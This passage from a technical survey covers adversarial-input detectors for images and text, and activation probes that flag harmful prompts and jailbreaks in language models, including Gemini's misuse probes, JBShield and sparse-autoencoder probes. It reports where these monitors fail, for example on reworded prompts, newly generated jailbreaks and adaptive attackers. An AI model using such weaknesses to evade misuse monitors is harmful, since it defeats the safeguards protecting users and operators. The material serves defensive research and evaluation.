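An attacker who took the detector into account did considerably better. With the ViT-B/16 encoder, the detector's average AUC over PGD, C&W and flow was 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10. Four detectors based on distances and densities in the encoder's output did worse under the same protocol, averaging from 0.656 to 0.693 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.648 to 0.752 on STL-10. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give few details of how the attack balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector, so a better-tuned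 attack might lower these figures further.

This study did not test a frozen detector on another dataset either. It used the same 70 prompts for every dataset, but each dataset had its own detector and benign averages. Such a test would be easy to run because a profile has 43 numbers whatever the image shows.

### Frozen detectors on a second image dataset

Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, transferred a detector from one dataset to another. The detector is a three-layer network, separate from the classifier it protects. They trained it so that the average size of its outputs, which they call energy, is low for benign images and high for attacked ones. It flags an image as attacked if the energy is above a threshold.

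Moitra and colleagues trained the network on Tiny-ImageNet, with PGD as the attack, then froze its weights and tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each dataset, they ran 200 benign images through the detector and set a new threshold at the energy that 95% of them stayed below. This adjustment is easy because it needs no attacked images or class labels. But with only 200 images, the actual false positive rate could easily be 2% or 8% instead of the intended 5%.

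Moitra and colleagues plot the results and say that the transferred detector did about as well on CIFAR-100 as detectors trained there. Those detectors had these AUCs:

| Attack on CIFAR-100 | AUC of detectors trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.98 |
| PGD, changes up to 8/255 | 0.98 |
| PGD, changes up to 4/255 | 0.96–0.97 |
| C&W | 0.75–0.79 |
| AutoAttack | 0.75–0.79 |

The detector seems to keep its weaknesses as well as its strengths when transferred. It does no better than chance on FAB, one of AutoAttack's components, with an AUC of 0.5 on the dataset it was trained on.

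The AUCs in this paper also don't seem to be true AUCs, because they change with the threshold and never exceed 0.98. They look like the average of the detection rate and the share of benign images that the detector accepts, which can't exceed 0.975 at a false positive rate of 5%. A value of 0.79 would then mean that the detector caught about 63% of the attacks. This fits another result in the paper, in which 39% of C&W images still fooled the classifier and escaped detection. If this reading is right, the figures are more useful than ordinary AUCs, because they also measure how well the new threshold works.

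The attackers knew nothing about the detector. Moitra and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier only.

Agarwal, Goswami and colleagues designed *DAMAD* for the same purpose. It combines texture statistics with features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild images. They tested it across databases, attacks and network architectures, and report that it compared well with earlier detectors. The six databases included the face collections Multi-PIE, MEDS and PaSC. These tests were more thorough than AmI's checks on CelebA and LFW, which included no adversarial photographs, but DAMAD does not use named facial parts.

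### Frozen detectors on other text

Text classifiers provide the clearest figures for moving a detector between datasets. Attackers usually replace a few words with near-synonyms until the label changes. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, look for those words by removing one word at a time. For each word xᵢ, they calculate

WDR(xᵢ) = (score of the predicted class without xᵢ) − (highest score of any other class without xᵢ),

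where the predicted class is the one for the complete text. A negative value means that removing this single word changes the label.

In one example, a film review calls the film "the worst trash I have ever seen". The attack replaces "worst" with "tough" and "sick" with "silly", which changes the classifier's label from negative to positive. Removing "tough" from the altered review gives a value of −3.64, because the label goes back to negative. Removing "worst" from the original review gives 3.43, so its label doesn't depend on one word. The detector sorts the values for all the words in a text and passes the list to XGBoost.

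This evidence is easy to understand because the detector can identify the suspicious word. But the feature measures how the classifier's output changes when a word is removed, and doesn't depend on the word's meaning. This may help the feature transfer, because the same calculation works for film reviews and news.

Mosca and colleagues trained one detector on IMDb film reviews and another on AG News articles, then tested both on other datasets without retraining. The attack was always PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms. The F1 score falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. The last column is an estimate from the other figures and assumes that F1 is an average over adversarial and benign texts.

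| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Detection rate | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | IMDb | 92.1 | 94.2% | About 10% |
| IMDb | AG News | 93.1 | 96.1% | About 10% |
| IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | 74.1 | 85.1% | About 36% |
| AG News | AG News | 93.6 | 94.8% | About 8% |
| AG News | IMDb | 91.4 | 93.0% | About 10% |
| AG News | Rotten Tomatoes | 75.8 | 78.5% | About 27% |

Moving the detector between film reviews and news made almost no difference, even though the subject, the number of classes and the protected classifier all changed. Moving it from one set of film reviews to another caused a large drop in performance, so similarity of subject was a poor guide to transfer. The likely reason for the drop is that the Rotten Tomatoes texts are mostly single sentences. Removing one word from such a short text can change the label even if nobody has attacked it, which would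 explain why most of the drop comes from false alarms.

Mosca and colleagues don't report a detector trained on Rotten Tomatoes, so some of the drop may be due to the dataset. FGWS, an earlier detector that looks for rare words, also did worse there, with an F1 of 78.9 compared with 89.5 on the other two datasets.

They also changed the attack and the network. The IMDb detector scored between 88.0 and 94.2 on three new attacks. It was trained with DistilBERT, and it scored 92.4 on the larger BERT but only about 84 on two older kinds of network. When the dataset, network and attack were all new (Yelp reviews, BERT and TextFooler), it scored 95.9, which is higher than its score on its own training conditions. The difficulty of the test can therefore matter more than how much has changed. The attacks were standard ones that didn't take the detector into account.

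*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) reports a similar test between Yelp and IMDb. GPS measures how strongly the network's internal representation of a text reacts to changes in the text's most important words. On the two measures, it scored 0.883 and 0.878 when trained on Yelp and tested on IMDb, and 0.902 and 0.855 in the other direction. The paper concludes that its features capture "universal adversarial signatures", but two collections of customer and film reviews are limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially given the results on Rotten Tomatoes.

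### Moving a detector to another network

FeatureLens uses only the image, so it can still be used when the protected classifier changes. Detectors that use the classifier's activations usually don't carry over to a new network, because nothing in training makes two networks store information in the same order or on the same scale.

GraphRectify is meant to preserve what such a detector has learned. Vashagh and Razavi-Far first train a detector on the old network. The detector takes activations from four stages of the network and reduces those from each stage to a list of 128 numbers, called a node. A graph module then compares the nodes and learns how the relations between stages differ in attacked images.

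To move the detector, they freeze the graph module and the final scoring step, and train only the parts that prepare the new network's activations:

1. Run the image through both the old and the new network.
2. Reduce the new network's activations to four nodes, using newly trained projections.
3. Correct each node with the matching node from the old network: ṽ = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old)), where R is a small trained network called a rectifier.
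4. Pass the corrected nodes to the frozen graph module.

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the rectifier can change each number in a node by at most 0.1. It can therefore adjust the new network's nodes but can't replace them with the old ones.

Training these parts requires images with class labels, because the attack that makes the adversarial copies uses the correct label to steer the network away from it. The "benign" and "adversarial" labels are then automatic, and nobody has to name or outline an attribute. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried training on between 1% and 100% of the training images, where 1% of CIFAR-10 is about 420 images.

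The tests of GraphRectify moved detectors from ResNet18 to ResNet34, from ResNet34 to ResNet18, and from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, a network with a different design. The attacks were designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. Averaged over all conditions, the AUC was 0.299 for the old detector without adaptation, 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network, and 0.877 for GraphRectify.

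The AUC of 0.299 is below 0.5, which means that attacked images usually looked less suspicious than benign ones. An attacker who knows the detector is trying to achieve this. For MobileNetV2, where the AUC was only 0.141, the layers also had different sizes, so the test used random projections. The MobileNetV2 result shows that the old detector can't be used directly, but not how much of what it had learned was still relevant.

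The benefit of GraphRectify depends on the dataset and the number of labelled images. Each cell gives the AUC for training from scratch, followed by the AUC for GraphRectify.

| Share of training images | CIFAR-10 (scratch, GraphRectify) | STL-10 (scratch, GraphRectify) | SVHN (scratch, GraphRectify) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.867, 0.826 | 0.727, 0.564 | 0.771, 0.903 |
| 5% | 0.910, 0.933 | 0.802, 0.758 | 0.838, 0.944 |
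| 25% | 0.905, 0.942 | 0.824, 0.869 | 0.834, 0.943 |
| 100% | 0.888, 0.932 | 0.840, 0.870 | 0.821, 0.954 |

With 1% of the images, reusing a detector did worse on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 than training a new one, although reuse should help most when labels are scarce. Results on CIFAR-10 did not improve between 25% and 100% of the images, but training stopped after five rounds of at most 2,560 images each. It therefore used at most 12,800 of the roughly 42,000 images in the full set, so the result doesn't show that extra labels are useless.

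Reusing the graph module alone didn't help either. The average AUC was 0.819 without the rectifiers, slightly below training from scratch, and it was the same with rectifiers but no information from the old network. The gain therefore depends on running the old network alongside the new one, which adds the computation of a second classifier for every image.

The advantage may also depend on a weakness in the attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far "detach" the old network's nodes, so gradients don't flow back through them. If the attack used the same code, it had no gradients for changing the image to influence the old network, but it had full gradients for the detector trained from scratch. GraphRectify's AUC was 0.836 against one-step FGSM and 0.912 against a 100-step attack, which should normally be harder to detect. This also suggests that the attacks were weaker than they could have been. Running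 them again with gradients through both networks, and with more weight on evading the detector, would show how much of the advantage is real.

The old threshold was a problem here too. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, GraphRectify was right on 70.8% of images, compared with 66.5% for training from scratch. The two networks always classified the same dataset, so GraphRectify was never tested on new images and a new network together.

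### Named attributes compared with statistics

None of these studies tests a frozen attribute-based detector and a frozen statistical one on the same new dataset, so they can't show whether nameable attributes transfer better or worse than statistical features. The frozen detectors that were tested on attacked inputs from a new dataset all use features without names, apart from individual words in text.

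FeatureLens can process any photograph, while UnMask needs extra work for each new class. The two kinds of feature should also fail for different reasons. A change of camera or compression would alter an image's frequency statistics more than it would affect whether a wheel is visible. A change of viewpoint could hide the wheel but leave the frequency statistics mostly unchanged.

The closest comparison is between versions of the response-profile detector on one dataset, CIFAR-10. Using the category scores alone, the detector caught 74.1% of PGD attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Adding just two numbers for how the scores change under small shifts and blurs raised this to 88.3%, and the full profile caught 92.9%. The stability statistics therefore helped considerably, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained and tested these versions on the same attack, so the result doesn't show which features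 would work on a new one.

For a direct test, researchers could run UnMask and FeatureLens on the same photographs and attacks, with both thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate. They would then run both detectors, with the same thresholds, on a second collection with the same classes. They would need to compare false positive rates as well as detection rates, given the results on Rotten Tomatoes.

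| Detector | Kind of feature | What changed after training | Result | Detector-aware attack in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmI | Neurons for named facial parts | Attacks; separately, benign photographs | Average detection rate 94%; false positive rate 9.91%, and 8.97% on CelebA | No, but Carlini evaded it by repeated attempts |
| UnMask | Named object parts | Attacks and source of photographs | AUC 0.950–0.969 on the class set with fewest shared parts | No |
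| *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* | Learned, without names | Attack | Average AUC above 0.98; below 50% from EAD to AutoAttack | No |
| FeatureLens, by Yang and colleagues | 51 image statistics | Attack | Average accuracy 95.22% with XGBoost | No |
| Response profiles, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Named categories and statistics | Attack | AUC 0.901–0.998 | Yes, in a separate test: average AUC 0.793 and 0.838 |
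| Energy detector, by Moitra and colleagues | Learned, without names | Dataset, attack and network; new threshold | Similar to detectors trained on CIFAR-100 | No |
| WDR, by Mosca and colleagues | Reaction to removing each word | Dataset and network | F1 of 91.4–93.1 between IMDb and AG News; 74.1–75.8 on Rotten Tomatoes | No |
| *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* | Reaction to changes in important words | Dataset | 0.855–0.902 on two measures | No |
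| GraphRectify, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far | Activations, without names | Network; projections and rectifiers retrained | AUC 0.877, compared with 0.840 from scratch | Yes, possibly without gradients through the old network |

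## Concept probes for harmful prompts in language models

The useful attributes of a prompt, the text that someone sends to a language model, are properties of the whole request rather than parts such as a nose or wheels. They include whether the prompt asks for help with a crime, whether a bad answer could seriously hurt somebody, and whether the prompt tries to manipulate the model. Detectors can test for these attributes with a probe on the model's activations, much as a CAV tests for stripes.

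UnMask flags a photograph when the parts it detects conflict with the classifier's label. A chatbot doesn't give a prompt a label to check against, so a probe for harmful intent flags any prompt in which it detects that intent. It can therefore flag openly harmful requests, which aren't adversarial in the usual sense, as well as jailbreaks, which are prompts altered so that the model complies with a request it would normally refuse.

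### Contrasting sets of prompts

Harmful intent can't be marked off as a distinct part of a prompt, so designers collect prompts that have the attribute and prompts that don't, and train a probe to separate them. Ideally, the two sets differ only in that attribute.

The easiest way to get labelled prompts for a probe is to combine existing collections. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security* to re-examine earlier probes. They took one public collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, and labelled each prompt by the collection it came from. This needs no manual annotation, but the collections may differ in length, topic and phrasing as well as harmfulness.

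McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tried to remove such differences. Their attribute is "high stakes", meaning that the model's answer could have serious consequences in the real world, as with medical advice. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write the prompts in pairs:

1. GPT-4o describes a high-stakes situation and a low-stakes one with the same subject and the same kind of people. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, while another class is losing interest in its compost bin.
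2. It writes one prompt for each situation. The two should be as similar as possible and share a tone, language, length and format.
3. It rates the stakes of each prompt, and its own confidence, from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues drop prompts with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8.
4. They train a classifier that only counts words, and remove prompts containing the words that give the answer away most, such as "minor" and "trivial".

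The final training set had about 8,000 prompts. Counting words was enough to classify 88.9% of the training data correctly, so it is hard to write about an emergency without using words such as "crisis".

People also disagree about stakes, as they do about facial attributes such as "big nose". McKenzie and colleagues labelled 20 samples from each of their six test datasets by hand. Two people agreed with each other on 77.6% of the samples, and with GPT-4o on 86.7%. On one dataset of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, people agreed with each other on only 58.3% of the samples.

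Specialised attributes require subject experts, as they do in medicine. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts chose and labelled the short attack prompts. They also supplied "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened. Many of these can only be written by someone who knows the subject, and they stop a probe from treating all talk of hacking as an attack.

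### How a linear probe learns the wrong attribute

The usual probe is a logistic regression, trained as follows:

1. Give each prompt a label y, which is 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Run the prompt through the language model and record the activations h at one layer. Wang and colleagues use those for the last token (a token is a word or part of a word), because they draw on everything before it. Other probes combine the activations for all tokens.
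3. Find a direction w and a constant b that make p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))) close to y. Training does this by minimising the average of −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p). The language model itself doesn't change.
4. Choose a threshold for p, ideally on prompts that the probe hasn't seen.

Step 3 does not specify which difference between the two sets the designers intended the probe to detect. Suppose a layer has only two activations, where the first rises with harmful intent and the second is higher for questions than for instructions. Suppose also that all the harmful training prompts are questions, with average activations of (1, 2), and all the harmless ones are instructions, with averages of (0, 0).

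A simple linear probe uses the difference between these averages, w = (1, 2), and flags a prompt if w·h is above 2.5, halfway between the two averages' scores.

| Prompt | Activations | Score | Flagged | In the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | (1, 2) | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless instruction | (0, 0) | 0 | No | Yes |
| Harmless question | (0, 2) | 4 | Yes, wrongly | No |
| Harmful instruction | (1, 0) | 1 | No, wrongly | No |

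Testing on more prompts from the same two collections would give 100% accuracy and hide the problem. If the designers add equal numbers of the two missing kinds, the harmful prompts average (1, 1) and the harmless ones (0, 1). The direction becomes (1, 0), and with a threshold of 0.5 the probe classifies all four kinds correctly. The model represented harmful intent equally well in both cases. Only the contrast between the sets changed, just as a CAV changes with its negative examples.

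### Prompts from other collections

Wang and colleagues tested whether this happens with real collections. They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, with at most 500 prompts from each source. They then tested the same probes on three collections not used in training, the harmless Dolly and the harmful HarmBench and AdvBench. Each cell gives the range across the seven models.

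| Harmful prompts in training | Accuracy on the training collections | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged | HarmBench prompts detected | AdvBench prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 4.8–11.0% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

In nine of the 14 cases, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones. A badly placed threshold alone probably doesn't explain this, since lowering it would flag more prompts from both datasets. The confound could be as simple as the one in the example, because Alpaca contains instructions and ForbiddenQuestions, as its name suggests, contains questions.

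The choice of layer made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models all did well on the training collections but detected between 23% and 46% of AdvBench prompts. Models without safety training gave similar results. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the answers were right for at least 96.5% of the prompts in both AdvBench and HarmBench. The probes had therefore learned something other than the harmfulness that the models could recognise.

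Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases. Tested on its own training collections, it had an accuracy of 84% to 100%, and usually more than 95%. High accuracy on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found harmful intent. But this comparison doesn't show that the probes and the classifier use the same clues, because it covered only the training collections.

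McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe far outperformed a classifier based on word statistics on new data. They trained the probe on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B, using only prompts written by GPT-4o. The six test datasets included conversations with chatbots, doctors' reports, social media posts about mental health and examples of models using software tools. The probe's average AUC on these datasets was 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on further prompts by GPT-4o. Probes on two smaller models reached 0.887 and 0.913.

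This is much better transfer than Wang and colleagues found, but the test was also easier in some respects:

- McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous prompts from the test datasets as well as from the training data. Real users will send plenty of them.
- They used parts of four of the six datasets during development. Of the two they held out completely, one gave an AUC of 0.90, but on the mental health posts the probe did worse than almost all the language models they compared it with.
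- The AUC didn't depend on a fixed threshold, which could have worked poorly because the probe's scores understated the stakes by different amounts on different datasets.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes prompts, while the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probe, so a small amount of labelling can partly make up for the distribution shift.

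The two studies differ in their attribute, training prompts, layer and scoring method, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the carefully matched pairs. It would help to write matched pairs for harmful intent, train a probe on them, and test it on HarmBench and Dolly at a fixed threshold.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

A more direct way to test for a confound is to remove the harm and keep the phrasing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o do this for four collections of harmful prompts, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes flagged 0% to 17.3% of them. Replacing the original classifier with others gave similar results.

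Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned typical ways of phrasing a request. They also found signs that the probes used alarming words as a second shortcut. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, which are safe but contain such words, as in a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

The instructions for removing the harm may have made the first result look worse. GPT-4o was told to use words that sound or look like the originals, and one suggested replacement for "launder money" is "lauder clothes". The edited prompt can resemble a misspelt harmful one, and a probe might react to that. Rephrasing could have removed this resemblance along with the typical phrasing. It would be useful to ask the language models directly about these prompts, since the study did so only for ordinary harmful and harmless collections.

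Zhang, Zhai and colleagues ran a similar test on their jailbreak detector in *JBShield* (2025), with mixed results. They took 850 jailbreak prompts and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. The detector still found a "toxic concept" in 81% of them on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, but in only 3% to 9% on Vicuna-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. So a probe can separate harm from phrasing in some models, but designers have to check each one, since even two sizes of Vicuna gave opposite results.

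The hard negatives in the Gemini study test the same ability with natural text. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 6.7% of the short ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge them, flagged 14.1%. The probe had been trained on other hard negatives, which may explain its lower rate. Its false positive rate was still almost ten times as high on these prompts as on ordinary traffic (0.7%), so a service used mainly by security professionals would get far more false alarms than a general chatbot.

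### Signs of manipulation

JBShield looks for two attributes at once. The "toxic concept" is what separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak concept" is what separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful ones. It needs 30 prompts of each of the three kinds and works as follows:

1. Pair the harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, and subtract the activations in each pair.
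2. Find the direction v_t that accounts for as much of these differences as possible. Do the same with jailbreak and harmful prompts to get v_j.
3. For a new prompt with activations e, calculate the cosine similarity between e minus the harmless average and v_t, and between e minus the harmful average and v_j.
4. Flag the prompt if both similarities are above their thresholds, which come from the same 90 prompts.

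Random pairing saves work, but it doesn't remove the other differences between the collections. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from AdvBench and another public collection, so the toxic direction may partly reflect differences in phrasing between them. When Zhang and colleagues looked up the words closest to this direction in Mistral-7B, they found "caution" and "warning" for plain harmful prompts. But when they replaced the harmful prompts with some kinds of jailbreak prompt, the closest words included "translate" and "decode", which describe a prompt's format rather than its danger.

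They report an average accuracy of 0.95 and an F1 score of 0.94 across five language models and nine kinds of jailbreak. This "accuracy" seems to be a detection rate, because several detectors in their comparison scored 0. A detector that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 0.5 on their test set, which they say had equal numbers of jailbreak and harmless prompts. If the 0.95 is a detection rate, the F1 score implies a false positive rate of roughly 7%.

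For these results, Zhang and colleagues calibrated JBShield separately for each kind of jailbreak, so no attack was held out. On Mistral-7B, they also calibrated it on one kind and tested it on another. In most cases, accuracy was above 0.84 and F1 was above 0.86, but for one kind F1 fell below 0.2, which they attribute to false alarms. The harmless prompts always came from Alpaca, so these tests changed only the attack. Wang and colleagues found large losses when the benign data changed too.

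Attacks designed with knowledge of JBShield succeeded in 4% of cases or fewer, averaged over the five models. That figure is for the complete defence, which also changes the model's activations after an alarm, so it isn't the detection rate.

### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues report transfer in the most detail, because they fixed each probe's threshold in advance and then measured its errors separately on nine kinds of prompt. Even for kinds in the training data, the test prompts were new examples or came from a different source. The table compares a plain linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the probe they selected and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge.

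| Test prompts and type of error | Kind used to train the probes | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | Yes | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security requests, flagged | Yes | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations, flagged | Yes | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long ordinary prompts, flagged | No | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
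| Short attack requests, missed | Yes | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests spread over a conversation, missed | Yes | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts, missed | No | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | No | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Newly generated jailbreaks, missed | No | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on very long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. If 20 tokens each score 10 and another 900,000 each score −1, the average is almost exactly −1, so the harmful request barely affects it. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. Both probes were trained only on shorter prompts, so the large improvement came from how the selected probe combines tokens and needed no additional labels. Another probe design did just as well after training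 on long prompts, but that training required 22 times the resources.

The selected probe still missed 42.5% of the newly generated jailbreaks, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it did better than Flash on known ones. A probe that does well on one set of unseen jailbreaks therefore may not do well on another. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

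They also say that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but their results don't show this. On their overall error measure, which weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 2.04% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 2.21%. That probe scores 2.50%, and the selected probe scores 2.64%.

The main advantage of probes is that they take little computation. The language model has already calculated the activations to answer the user, so the probe adds only a few simple operations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe uses less than one ten-thousandth of the computation of a language model used as a judge. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. McKenzie and colleagues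 likewise found that most such combinations did better than either component alone.

Even the selected probe needs a second check, because in the service described earlier, with 10 attacks among 10,000 inputs, it would catch about 9 short attack requests but raise about 70 false alarms.

Google has since deployed misuse probes based on this work in public versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets, not live traffic, where the mix of prompts will differ.

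### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers can often name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For example, one feature in Google's Gemma-2-9B responds to mentions of living rooms.

A probe that uses such features might transfer better than one on the original activations, because it could rely on only a few meaningful attributes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they picked the features whose averages differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared it with five kinds of probe on the original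 activations.

With plenty of balanced data, the autoencoder probe scored best in validation on only 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding it to the available methods slightly lowered average test performance. It also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

For eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the test data, for example by translating the text or altering the spelling of names. Plain logistic regression usually transferred better than the autoencoder probe. None of the tasks included harmful prompts, but the results give no reason to expect that named features would transfer better in a jailbreak detector.

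The names did help explain some failures. Kantamneni and colleagues had another language model rank eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and kept only the top one. On the changed data, this raised the AUC by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a task about logical entailment. For a third task, they report a rise of 0.077 but interpret it as evidence that all eight features were necessary. The AUC therefore probably fell. When building a probe for harmful intent, a designer could likewise use names to find and remove a feature that responds to questions. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods without an autoencoder could also expose misleading patterns in the training data.
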